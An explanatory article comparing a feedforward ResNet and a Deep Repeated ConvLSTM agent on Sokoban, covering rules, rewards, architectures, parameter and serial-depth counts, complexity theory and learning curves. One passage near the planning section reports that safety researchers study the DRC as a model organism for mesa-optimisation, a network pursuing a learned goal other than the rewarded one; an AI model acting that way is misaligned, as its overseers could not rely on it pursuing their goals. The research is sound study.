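# Feedforward ResNet and Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agents on Sokoban: what their differences show about recurrence and planning

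## What are Sokoban, the ResNet agent and the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agent?

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked storage squares. AI researchers use it to test planning, because a careless push early in a level can make it impossible to finish. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained several neural networks to play it by trial and error. One was a residual network (ResNet), a standard design from image recognition, which computed each move from the current board alone. Another was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that runs its layers several times before each move and keeps its internal activations from one move to the next.

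Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) reported in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that the DRC learned faster than the ResNet, solved more levels, and solved still more when it had time to compute before its first move. They took this as evidence that the network had learned to plan, although it had no built-in planner. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from recurrence. The two networks differ in several other ways, and the test with extra computing time only works for a network with memory, so interpreting the results depends on the details of the game, the training and both designs.

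### The puzzle

DeepMind's version of Sokoban has a board of 10 by 10 squares. The outermost ring is always wall, so play takes place on the 8 by 8 squares inside, some of which are wall too. Each level has four boxes and four targets, and any box may go on any target. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. The player cannot pull boxes, but walking into one pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it holds neither a wall nor another box.

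Boxes cannot be pulled, so some mistakes are permanent. A position from which the level can no longer be solved is called a deadlock. For example, with rows and columns numbered 1 to 10 from the top left, a box might be at row 2, column 3, with the player just to its right at column 4. If the player steps left, the box slides to row 2, column 2, a corner of the playable area with wall above it and to its left. The player would have to stand in column 1 to push the box right, or in row 1 to push it down, but both of those squares are wall. The box can never move again, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost, because the four targets need four boxes. The game does not indicate this, and the player can keep moving and pushing the other three boxes until time runs out.

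Many deadlocks are less obvious than a box in a corner. The player can still push a box on row 2 left or right, but can never move it off the row, because pushing it down would again require standing inside the outer wall. If row 2 has no target, the level became unsolvable when the box reached that row. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other, so the player can't move either one. A box on a target may also block the only corridor to another target, so a push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable. To avoid that, the player has to work out in advance where the other boxes will go and in what order.

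Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of level in an earlier DeepMind paper, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They said they chose Sokoban because its irreversible moves force human players to plan, and they expected artificial agents to benefit from looking ahead too. Their program generated a new level for every episode. Fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats, so an agent could not rely on memorised solutions.

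In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban, with boards of any size allowed, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Culberson showed how to turn any Turing machine with a finite tape into a Sokoban level that can be solved exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input.

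Papers on Sokoban agents routinely cite this proof, but it concerns how difficulty grows with board size, and DeepMind's board is small. With four identical boxes and one player on at most 64 open squares, there are at most about 38 million positions, which an ordinary computer can search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI replicated the DeepMind agents and computed optimal solutions with A\*, a classical search algorithm. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor. The levels are still a fair test for a neural network because it has a small, fixed amount of computation for each move, has to learn the rules from experience, and gets no second try after a bad push.

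### Levels and rewards

DeepMind published its levels under the name Boxoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, sort them into three sets by difficulty:

| Set | Training levels | Validation levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 450,000 | 50,000 | none |
| Hard | 3,332 in a single undivided set | | |

Papers label the level sets differently, so two scores "on the test set" may come from different levels. Guez and colleagues list the sets of 100,000 and 50,000 levels as "test" levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues report their unfiltered scores on the set of 1,000 and their medium scores on what they call the validation set.

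The unfiltered levels come from the 2017 generator, which works backwards from a solved position. A random walk first carves corridors out of a solid block of wall. The program then places the targets and the player at random, puts a box on every target, and searches up to a million positions that the player can reach by pulling boxes away. It keeps the position with the highest score, which is the number of times the player switched from one box to another multiplied by the total distance of the boxes from their starting squares. Every pull is a push in reverse, so each level has a solution. The median solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 moves long. The medium and hard sets come from the same generator and consist of levels that earlier DRC agents had failed to solve.

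An agent moving at random would almost never finish a level, so it would almost never receive a reward for finishing. Weber and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards along the way. Their agent got 10 points for completing the level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target, so that it couldn't collect points by moving the same box on and off. It also lost 0.1 points per step, to encourage speed. Episodes ended after 120 steps.

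Guez and colleagues write that they follow this scheme, but they give the step penalty as 0.01, while Taufeeque and colleagues use 0.1. Neither paper makes clear whether the smaller figure is a misprint or a real change. An agent that solves a level in 30 moves, pushing each box onto its target once, scores 11 points with the larger penalty and 13.7 with the smaller. An agent that reaches the step limit without placing a box scores −12 or −1.2, respectively.

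The effect on behaviour is probably smaller than you would expect from these numbers, because the step penalty is only one source of time pressure. Both teams also discounted future reward by 3% per step. Ten points 30 steps ahead then count for about 4, and each further step of delay takes off roughly another 0.12. Wasting time therefore lowers an agent's return under either version of the scheme.

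### Learning from reward alone

Both agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning. They adjust their behavior based on the rewards they collect while playing, and they have no built-in game rules, simulator or search procedure. Neither has a separate network for predicting the next screen, as the 2017 agent of Weber and colleagues did. Before each move, that agent ran its network several steps forward to predict where different moves might lead.

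The particular method is an actor-critic one. At every environment step, that is, one cycle of receiving an observation and taking an action, the network produces two outputs. The first, the policy or "actor", is a probability for each available move. The second, the value or "critic", is an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. The agent draws a move from the policy and plays it. Afterwards the training program compares the reward that followed with the critic's estimate. If the outcome was better than the estimate, the program changes the weights so that the chosen move becomes more probable in similar positions; if it was worse, less probable. In symbols, the policy weights move in the direction

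$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the return that followed step $t$, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$ is the change of weights that most raises the probability of the move $a_t$. The training program also corrects the critic towards $g_t$. In practice $g_t$ is partly an estimate itself, because the program cuts the sum of rewards short and fills in the rest with the critic's own output.

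DeepMind ran the training on IMPALA, a distributed system in which 200 copies of the agent played in parallel and sent their games to a central learner. The copies use slightly older weights than the learner, and a correction called V-trace compensates for the difference.

Both teams trained on segments of 20 environment steps. In the DRC, training can trace an outcome back through the recurrent activations of the whole segment, so it can strengthen a computation at one step because it was useful several steps later. The ResNet carries no activations from one step to the next, so only the rewards connect its steps during training.

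### The ResNet

Both networks treat the board as a stack of grids, called channels. The observation has three channels, for red, green and blue, and deeper layers have 32 or 64. A convolution computes each square of a new grid as a weighted sum of the values in a small window around the same square in the old grids. It uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so a network that learns to detect a pattern in one place, such as a box with a wall above it, can detect it everywhere else. The drawback is that a 3 by 3 window moves information only one square per layer. Between convolutions the network applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution.

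A residual block takes an input $x$, computes some function $F(x)$, and outputs $x + F(x)$. Each block thus adds a correction to a running sum that passes through the network. This makes deep networks easier to train and lets later blocks refine a rough answer from earlier ones.

The Sokoban ResNet has nine blocks in a row. As Taufeeque and colleagues describe it, each block starts with a convolution, followed by two sub-blocks that each apply a ReLU and another convolution, then add the result to the sub-block's input. The first two blocks have 32 channels and the other seven have 64. In the 2019 version, the observation was an 80 by 80 pixel image with a small picture for each square, and the first two blocks also shrank it to a 10 by 10 grid. The replication used one coloured pixel per square, so the blocks did not need to shrink the image. After the ninth block, the network flattens the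 grid into a list of numbers, passes it through a layer of 256 units, and computes the policy and the value from that layer's output.

The ResNet agent keeps no information between steps. After each move it receives the new board and computes everything again, so the same board always produces the same probabilities. It has to form any plan within one pass through the nine blocks, then form it again for the next move.

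### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

A recurrent network feeds some of its own activations back in at the next step. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a widely used design for this. It holds a cell state $c$, which serves as its memory, and an output $h$. At each update it computes a proposal $Z$ for new content and three gates, $F$, $G$ and $O$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

$$c_{new} = F \odot c_{old} + G \odot Z, \qquad h_{new} = O \odot \tanh(c_{new})$$

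The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate $F$ sets how much of each stored value the memory keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate $G$ sets how much of the proposal enters the memory, and the output gate $O$ sets how much of the memory appears in $h$. The network computes all three gates from its current input and its previous output, using learned weights.

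A ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses convolutions instead of the usual matrix multiplications, so its memory has the shape of the board. Each layer of the Sokoban agent stores 32 numbers in $c$ and 32 in $h$ for each of the 100 squares, which lets it keep information about a square at that square's position.

Guez and colleagues stacked $D$ such layers and ran the whole stack $N$ times in every environment step, which gives the notation DRC($D$,$N$). One pass through the stack is a tick. Let $i_t$ be the observation at step $t$ after a small convolutional encoder has processed it, $s_{t-1}$ all the cell states and outputs that remain from the step before, and $f$ one pass through the stack. Then

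$$s_t = f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t)$$

with $f$ applied $N$ times. The weights are the same at every tick, and so is the encoded observation; only the state changes. The layers within the stack each have weights of their own. At each tick, layer $d$ computes

$$(c_{new},\, h_{new}) = \mathrm{ConvLSTM}_d\,(c_{old},\; h_{old},\; h_{below},\; p,\; i_t)$$

where $c_{old}$ and $h_{old}$ are the layer's own cell state and output from the tick before, $h_{below}$ is the fresh output of the layer below, and $p$ is a summary of $h_{old}$ over the whole board. At the first tick, the "tick before" is the last tick of the preceding environment step. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so in place of $h_{below}$ it receives the latest output of the top layer.

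The 2019 team obtained its best results in most domains with DRC(3,3). At each environment step, two convolutional layers encode the picture of the board as a 10 by 10 grid with 32 channels. The network also carries over a $c$ and an $h$ for each of its three ConvLSTM layers from the previous step, 19,200 numbers in all. In the first tick, layer 1 combines the encoded picture with its own $c$ and $h$ and with layer 3's output from the end of the previous step. Layer 2 then combines the encoded picture with its own $c$ and $h$ and with the output layer 1 has just computed. Layer 3 does the same with layer 2's output.

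The second tick repeats all this with the same picture, except that layer 1 now receives layer 3's output from the first tick. The third tick does the same with layer 3's output from the second. Each application of a layer uses the result of the one before it, so nine run in sequence between the picture and the move. A layer of 256 units then turns layer 3's final output into the policy and the value. In the 2019 design, a shortcut also brings the encoded picture to this point. The agent makes its move, and the three cell states and three outputs carry over to the next step.

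The ordinary connections between layers only carry results up, from layer 1 to layers 2 and 3. The feedback from the top layer to the bottom one gives layer 1 access to what layers 2 and 3 have computed.

The summary $p$ compensates for the short reach of convolutions. With 3 by 3 windows, a signal takes seven of the nine layer applications that DRC(3,3) has in a step to cross the playable area. The network therefore takes the maximum and the average of each channel over the whole board, mixes them through a learned linear layer, and copies the result onto every square as an extra input for the next tick. Weber and colleagues introduced this method, called "pool-and-inject", for a model of a Pac-Man-like game, where a ghost's movement depends on a player who may be at the far end of the maze. The summary can show that a feature is present somewhere on the board, but not where. Another input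 channel, with ones along the edge of the board and zeros inside, marks the boundary, which a convolution could not otherwise locate.

The DRC is recurrent in two ways. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) distinguish temporal recurrence, in which a network carries its state from one environment step to the next, from depth recurrence, in which it passes over the same observation repeatedly before acting. The 2019 DRC has both, and the ResNet has neither. Wiping the DRC's state after every move would leave only depth recurrence, while running a single tick per step would leave only temporal recurrence. So when the DRC beats the ResNet, the cause may be the carried state, the repeated ticks, or the gates and the pooled summary.

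Later papers also use the name DRC(3,3) for slightly different networks. The network in the FAR.AI replication takes one pixel per square as input and uses tanh for the output gate, so the gate's values can be negative. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave their agent an 8 by 8 grid of symbols instead of an image and trained it for 250 million steps, compared with about 2 billion in the replication. The networks have nearly the same recurrent core, but one network's scores do not apply exactly to another.

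### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether a network with no built-in planner was planning. Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment. They thought this too narrow, because a network that had learned to imitate such a planner almost perfectly would have its foresight without its mechanism. They proposed three behavioural marks of planning instead.

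One is generalisation. There are so many possible layouts that a simple mapping from boards to moves should have trouble covering them, whereas a planner can work out what to do in each new one. The team tested this on levels the agents had not seen in training, including harder levels and levels with more boxes.

Data efficiency is another. The rules of chess take far fewer examples to learn than the value of every chess position, so an agent that learns something like the rules and plans with them should need less experience. The team tested this mainly by limiting training to 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 distinct levels. The number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given solve rate is a separate measure.

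The remaining mark is the use of extra thinking time. A longer search should find better moves, which should matter most where mistakes can't be undone. At the start of a level, the team replaced up to ten of the agent's actions with one that does nothing, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same.

None of this is conclusive. Bush and colleagues object that complicated learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour. For them, an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions under their influence. Checking this requires looking at the agent's activations. The thinking-time test is also limited in a comparison with the ResNet, because a network that carries no state between steps computes the same answer from the same board however long it waits. A ResNet that planned flawlessly within each step would still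 gain nothing from the extra steps.

Safety researchers began studying the DRC because a network that plans internally might pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded, a possibility they discuss as mesa-optimisation. The DRC is small enough to analyse in detail, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a "model organism" for studying how learned goals and learned planning work inside such a network.

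## How do the two networks differ in size, computation and serial depth?

The Sokoban ResNet probably had about 2.4 times as many parameters as DRC(3,3), which outperformed it. Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt both networks from Guez and colleagues' 2019 description and counted 3,068,421 parameters for the ResNet and 1,285,125 for DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues had listed 52,584,982 and 2,042,376 trainable parameters, a ratio of about 26, but their ResNet figure is almost certainly wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues asked the original team about the mismatch and report that the real sizes were comparable to their own and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors.

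The correction matters because a ResNet with 52.6 million parameters might have lost by being too large to train well on the available experience. That explanation is less likely for a network of ordinary size, with 3 million parameters.

### Recounting the parameters

The replication's totals follow from its layer sizes. A convolution with a $k$ by $k$ window, $a$ input channels and $b$ output channels has $k^2ab$ weights, plus one bias for each output channel. The ResNet has nine blocks of three convolutions, 27 in all, and every window is 4 by 4:

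| Number of convolutions | Channels in and out | Parameters in each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 32 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| 5 | 32 to 32 | 16,416 | 82,080 |
| 1 | 32 to 64 | 32,832 | 32,832 |
| 20 | 64 to 64 | 65,600 | 1,312,000 |

The convolutions therefore have 1,428,480 parameters. The last convolution produces 64 channels on 100 squares, or 6,400 numbers, and connecting these to the layer of 256 units adds 1,638,656 parameters. The outputs for the four moves and the value add 1,285. The total is 3,068,421, the same as the replication's figure.

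In DRC(3,3), the two convolutions that encode the picture have 17,984 parameters. Each recurrent layer then runs a 3 by 3 convolution on 128 input channels: 32 each for the encoded picture, the layer's own previous output, the output of the layer below and the board-wide summary. The convolution has 128 output channels, 32 for each of the three gates and 32 for the proposed new content, so it has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. The channel that marks the edge of the board adds 1,152 weights, and there are 128 biases. The summary adds 64 weights, one for the maximum and one for the average of each of its 32 channels. One recurrent layer has 148,800 parameters in total, and three have 446,400. The layer of 256 units receives only 32 channels, so it has 819,456 parameters, and the outputs again have 1,285. The total is 1,285,125, which also matches.

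More than half of each network's parameters are in the layer of 256 units, which only turns the finished grid into a move and a value. Without that layer and the outputs, the ResNet has about 1.43 million parameters and the DRC 0.46 million, so the ResNet is about three times as large in the layers that do most of the computation.

The same method suggests where the 52.6 million came from. The layers Guez and colleagues list for their Sokoban ResNet have about 3.17 million parameters in total, slightly more than in the replication because their first block had 8 by 8 windows. For three other networks in their paper, the method gives exactly the published totals: a plain convolutional network for Sokoban (2,089,222), a ResNet for the simplified Pac-Man game MiniPacman (2,490,902) and a ResNet for Boxworld, a puzzle with keys and locked boxes (3,814,197).

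The odd figure exactly matches the parameter count of the MiniPacman ResNet when it is connected to Sokoban's 80 by 80 pixel images, which is 52,584,982. That design never shrinks its input, so the layer of 256 units receives 204,800 numbers and has 52.4 million parameters by itself. Guez and colleagues tried several ResNets for each game and kept the best one, so the count may belong to a candidate they rejected. The larger network probably didn't produce the published results, because their description of the Sokoban ResNet fits the smaller one and the replication's ResNet learned at a rate compatible with the 2019 curve.

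The two parameter counts for DRC(3,3), 2.0 and 1.3 million, probably differ because of the shortcut in the 2019 design. If the shortcut fed the encoded picture to the 256-unit layer as 32 extra channels, that layer had 819,200 more weights and the whole network had about 2.1 million parameters, within roughly 3% of the higher count.

### Arithmetic per environment step

Parameter count is a poor measure of computation because a convolution applies each weight at all 100 squares, and the DRC's recurrent layers repeat this at every tick. Neither team reports the total arithmetic, but the layer sizes are enough to estimate it.

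For the replication's 10 by 10 inputs, the ResNet does about 143 million multiplications in its convolutions and 1.6 million in the layers after them, for a total of 144 million per environment step. DRC(3,3) does 1.8 million in its encoder, 14.9 million each time it applies a recurrent layer, and 0.8 million at the end. It applies recurrent layers nine times per environment step, so its total is about 136 million. These figures count convolution windows that extend past the edge of the board as full, and leave out the multiplications inside the gates, which total less than 0.1 million.

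So the smaller network does nearly as much arithmetic as the larger one. It could do less, because the encoded picture stays the same for all three ticks. Computing the picture's contribution to each layer once and storing it would save about 22 million multiplications. With the larger images of 2019, the ResNet's first block needed more computation, and the same count gives roughly 196 million multiplications for the ResNet and 139 million for DRC(3,3). More arithmetic per move therefore can't explain the DRC's lead in either version.

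DRC(1,1), the smallest version, has one recurrent layer and one tick. It does only about an eighth of the ResNet's arithmetic, so comparing the two shows little about the effect of recurrence when computation is equal. Guez and colleagues write that DRC(3,3) needs about three times as much computation as DRC(1,1), but it needs seven to eight times as many multiplications, about 136 million against 17.5 million in the replication. They may have meant running time, which also depends on the hardware.

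### Serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Two networks can do the same amount of arithmetic but differ in serial depth. The ResNet has 27 convolutions in sequence between the picture and the final layers. DRC(3,3) has 11 in sequence within one environment step, two in the encoder and nine recurrent. Both networks then pass the result through the layer of 256 units and the outputs, which adds the same depth to each.

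Anokhin and colleagues approximate the work per step as the number of sequential stages times the parallel work at each stage. The DRC is shallow and wide, meaning it has few stages but does more work at each. One application of a recurrent layer takes 14.9 million multiplications, while a typical ResNet convolution takes 6.6 million.

The DRC would be even shallower without the feedback from its top layer to its bottom layer. Layer 1 could begin its second tick while layer 2 was still computing its first, so the longest chain through the recurrent layers in one step would be five layers long. With the feedback, layer 1 has to wait for layer 3 to finish each tick before starting the next, so the chain passes through every layer at every tick.

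Over several steps the order reverses. The ResNet starts again from the new board after each move, so its chain never exceeds 27. The DRC continues from its carried state, which adds nine convolutions at each step:

| Environment step | Longest chain, ResNet | Longest chain, DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 11 |
| 2 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 29 |
| 30 | 27 | 272 |
| 120 | 27 | 1,082 |

The DRC's chain of serial computation becomes longer than the ResNet's on the third step, and by step 30 it is ten times as long. The median optimal solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 steps long.

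Counting convolutions can overstate serial depth, since two in a row with nothing nonlinear between them are equivalent to one larger convolution. In the replication, the ResNet applies a ReLU before only 18 of its 27 convolutions, and the DRC's encoder has no nonlinear function. The ResNet therefore has 18 nonlinear stages, while the DRC gains nine per step. By this count, the DRC matches the ResNet on the second step and still passes it on the third.

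These counts are upper limits, and the DRC's useful computation may be much less. The newest observation passes through only 11 convolutions before the agent moves. The longer chains start from older observations, so they help only if work done on an earlier board is still relevant. Anokhin and colleagues point out that earlier work would be worthless if every step posed a new, independent problem. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and changes only when the agent moves, so a plan for the fourth box made on step 2 is usually still good on step 5.

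The gates also let a layer keep its memory almost unchanged, in which case much of the chain only stores a result. Training uses segments of 20 environment steps, so it can propagate gradients back through at most 180 recurrent convolutions. Anything useful the network does over longer chains must come from what it learned on shorter ones.

The ResNet agent still has some access to its earlier decisions, because its moves change the board. If it has pushed a box halfway down a corridor, the box's new position is a reason to keep pushing. But it can store only what it can represent with the positions of the boxes and the player, and changing those positions takes moves. Guez and colleagues point out that a deep feedforward network could in principle carry out an iterative procedure within a single step, but it cannot save partial results for the next step.

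### How far information travels

A network can take a box into account only if information about the box's position reaches the part of the grid where it matters. Both networks can connect any two squares within one environment step, even though the DRC's windows are small.

Two squares in the playable area are at most seven rows or columns apart. A 4 by 4 window extends two squares in one direction and only one in the other, but even in the shorter direction the ResNet covers this distance in its first seven convolutions and has 20 left. In the DRC, the encoder covers two squares and the first five recurrent convolutions cover the other five, which leaves four convolutions. Information can also cross the board faster, through the DRC's board-wide summary or through the layer of 256 units in both networks. The ResNet has more convolutions left after information has crossed the board, so it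 should have the advantage if reach were the deciding factor.

Walking distance is harder to cover than straight-line distance. A corridor that folds back and forth through the 8 by 8 playable area can be 35 squares long. One simple way to check whether the player can walk through it is to mark the player's square as reachable, then repeatedly mark the open neighbours of marked squares. Reaching the far end takes 34 rounds. If each layer application does one round, the DRC would finish on its fourth environment step. The ResNet might not finish within its 27 convolutions, although it could learn a quicker method, such as marking squares from both ends of the corridor at once.

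A test by Taufeeque and colleagues shows that more serial computation doesn't guarantee a longer plan. They replaced the DRC's final layers, which only accept a 10 by 10 grid, with simple readouts that work on a grid of any size. Then they built levels in which the agent has to push boxes from left to right through a zigzag of vertical lanes. The agent solved these levels up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed at 16 by 16 and above. In the larger levels it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route. Extra thinking steps did not help, however many the team added, because the network had not learned a procedure that could use them.

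### Why planning might need a long chain

Suppose a plan is to push box A to the right, walk around it and push box B down into the space A left. The second push depends on where A ended up and whether the player can still get behind B. Similarly, to check the tenth push of a plan, you need to know the position after the ninth. The obvious method is to simulate the pushes in order, which takes a chain of operations as long as the plan.

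A problem with an obvious step-by-step method may still have a faster one. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, takes only three rounds. Combining in pairs also works for some problems in which order matters. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the example of five balls and a list of swaps such as "swap ball 1 and 3". To find where ball 5 ends up, you can combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those, and so on. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

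The combined effect of several swaps is easy to write down because five balls have only 120 possible arrangements. In Sokoban, the combined effect of several pushes is a rule that gives a result for every position they might start from, and one level can have up to 38 million positions. A network could still find good shortcuts for common patterns, such as a row of boxes that all have to leave through the same door. But nobody has a general shortcut of this kind for Sokoban, which is the intuitive argument for serial computation.

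### What theory says about fixed depth and recurrence

In complexity theory, a precise version of the question is which problems a type of network with a fixed number of layers can still solve as its input grows. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates plus threshold gates, which switch on when at least a certain number of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input size, but each gate may have only a few inputs.

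Merrill and colleagues proved that common state-space models with a fixed number of layers stay within TC⁰, as earlier work had shown for transformers. State-space models also update a state from one input to the next, but the update is simple enough to compute for the whole sequence in parallel. The five-ball problem is NC¹-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most researchers believe, no such model with a fixed number of layers can track swaps through lists of every length. A recurrent network with a single layer can do this by storing the current arrangement and updating it after each swap.

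Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained models to multiply sequences of elements from three mathematical groups, each with 60 elements, then looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. One recurrent layer was enough for every length they tested. For the two groups where the order of multiplication matters, the transformers and the common state-space models needed more layers as sequences grew longer. Fixed-depth circuits can in theory solve the problem for one of those two groups, but the models still needed extra layers. So there may be a fixed-depth solution that the architecture can't express or training can't find, and serial depth can help in practice even where the theorems don't show that it's necessary.

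*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that ordinary feedforward networks with fixed depth, polynomial width and fixed numerical precision are confined to TC⁰. This limit applies to the Sokoban ResNet because a convolution is a feedforward layer that repeats its weights across the grid. Networks that carry a state or repeat their layers can go beyond TC⁰, provided that the number of repetitions grows with the size of the problem.

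That condition matters for the DRC because its number of ticks does not grow with the problem. DRC(3,3) always runs three ticks per environment step, so within a step it is also a fixed-depth network, and a shallower one than the ResNet. Its depth can increase only through the state it carries from one step to the next. Any advantage that theory predicts for the DRC would therefore come from computation that continues over many moves, and there is no theoretical reason to expect a better first move.

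A recurrent network's computational power also depends on whether its new state is a linear function of the old one. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) shows that circuits only slightly deeper than those for transformers can simulate linear recurrent networks. Nonlinear ones can solve problems that are complete for L, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows logarithmically with input size. With enough numerical precision, they can also solve problems that are complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The DRC is nonlinear because its gates depend on its previous output. In the paper's experiments, only nonlinear recurrent networks did well on a graph connectivity task, which is closely related to determining whether the player can walk from one square to another.

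All of these separations rest on conjectures. When the 2026 paper appeared, no one had proved that the classes from TC⁰ up to P differ. If they were equal, fixed-depth networks would face no such barrier.

### What the theorems leave open for a 10 by 10 board

None of this proves that Sokoban agents need recurrence. Liu and colleagues prove that any near-optimal policy requires serial computation in certain decision problems, but they constructed those problems for the proof. They also note that such results concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most instances in practice. For problems harder than P, they write, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation rather than its serial order. General Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is very probably harder than P. On the hardest very large levels, a recurrent network that ran for any reasonable time would also fail.

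*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) analyses Sokoban and five other standard planning problems. Its method works backwards from the goal, replacing it with the conditions needed to achieve it, then replacing those in turn. Finding a path this way takes a circuit whose depth is proportional to the path's length. Most of the six problems need unlimited depth but only a fixed width, which is roughly the number of conditions to keep track of at once. Sokoban is the exception, because it needs unlimited width too. By this analysis, ever larger Sokoban levels would require a network with more stages and more capacity at each stage.

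But DeepMind's levels all have the same board size, so there are finitely many inputs, and a shallow network could in principle store the right move for each. That network would be extremely wide, since the walls alone can take up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) arrangements in the playable area. Because it could exist, though, no theorem about growing problems can show that 27 layers are too few for this board.

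Between a lookup table and a simulation that goes one square at a time, there are many possible trade-offs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) contains a useful example: for any number of layers $d$, some transformer with $d$ layers can decide whether two points are connected in any graph with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

points. A graph of the 64 playable squares needs 32 layers by this formula, and two more layers double the size of graph it can handle. Logarithmic depth is enough because two points are connected if both connect to some midpoint, so each round can double the length of the paths it has found. The cost is width. For $n$ points the construction uses more than $n^2 + n^3$ input positions, about 266,000 for 64 squares, while the Sokoban ResNet has a grid of 100. The formula is also a guarantee rather than a minimum, so a smaller network might do the same job.

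The theory doesn't establish how much extra width would make up for less depth in networks as small as these two, or predict what model-free training will find. Liu and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning result in which a feedforward network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 on a simulated humanoid, so depth helped more than width on that task. A ResNet with 27 convolutions already has considerable depth, but experiments are needed to determine whether it has enough for four boxes on a 10 by 10 board.

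## Which agent learns from less experience?

DRC(3,3) learns Sokoban from several times less experience than the ResNet. Guez and colleagues tested both agents on unfiltered levels held out of training. After 20 million environment steps, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of these levels and the ResNet solved 14%. After 1 billion steps, the gap had narrowed, with DRC(3,3) solving 99% and the ResNet 96%.

Experience can also mean the number of different levels an agent trains on, but the comparisons of the DRC with the ResNet measure only steps. In the 2019 experiment with restricted sets of levels, the team compared DRC(3,3) with the smaller DRC(1,1).

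### The 2019 learning curves

Guez and colleagues trained several other networks on the same levels:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Agent with a learned model (the 2017 design) | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM, three layers and three ticks | 5% | 74% |

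The flat LSTM has as many layers and ticks as DRC(3,3), but each layer stores a list of 200 numbers instead of a grid. It learned more slowly than either feedforward network, so recurrence alone does not produce fast learning in Sokoban.

The plain convolutional network has nine convolutions in sequence and no skip connections. It was ahead of the ResNet at 20 million steps but behind it at 1 billion, so early speed is a poor guide to final skill. The ResNet's 27 convolutions may have slowed its start. But depth within a step can't explain the DRC's early lead over the plain network, because the DRC has 11 convolutions in sequence per step, close to the plain network's nine.

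The gap between the two agents shrinks with training. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), a paper about an agent that learns to plan with a learned model of the game, gives the 2019 scores at 50 million steps as 93% for the DRC and 45% for the ResNet. The difference is 66 points at 20 million steps, 48 at 50 million and 3 at 1 billion. At 1 billion steps, both agents are close to the maximum, which keeps the difference small, but the ResNet still failed four times as often as the DRC by the 2019 team's count.

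Each 2019 curve for these networks averages five runs. The central learner updated the weights after every batch of 32 segments of 20 steps (640 steps), or about 31,000 times in 20 million steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.0004 and fell to zero over 1.5 billion steps.

The team tuned their training settings on the DRC in Sokoban, so the ResNet may have trained with settings that suited the DRC better. But the ResNet had the advantage that the team tried several designs for it in each game and kept the best one. For the plain network, they extended the DRC's encoder with more layers.

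### How much experience does the DRC save?

Taufeeque and colleagues trained both networks for twice as long and tested them on the 1,000 unfiltered test levels:

| Environment steps | ResNet solved | DRC(3,3) solved | ResNet unsolved levels | DRC(3,3) unsolved levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 122 | 46 |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 69 | 21 |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 46 | 8 |
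| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 21 | 7 |

The DRC needed less experience than the ResNet to reach the same scores. It solved 95.4% of levels after 100 million steps, while the ResNet needed 1 billion, ten times as many. The DRC reached 97.9% after 500 million steps and the ResNet after 2 billion, four times as many.

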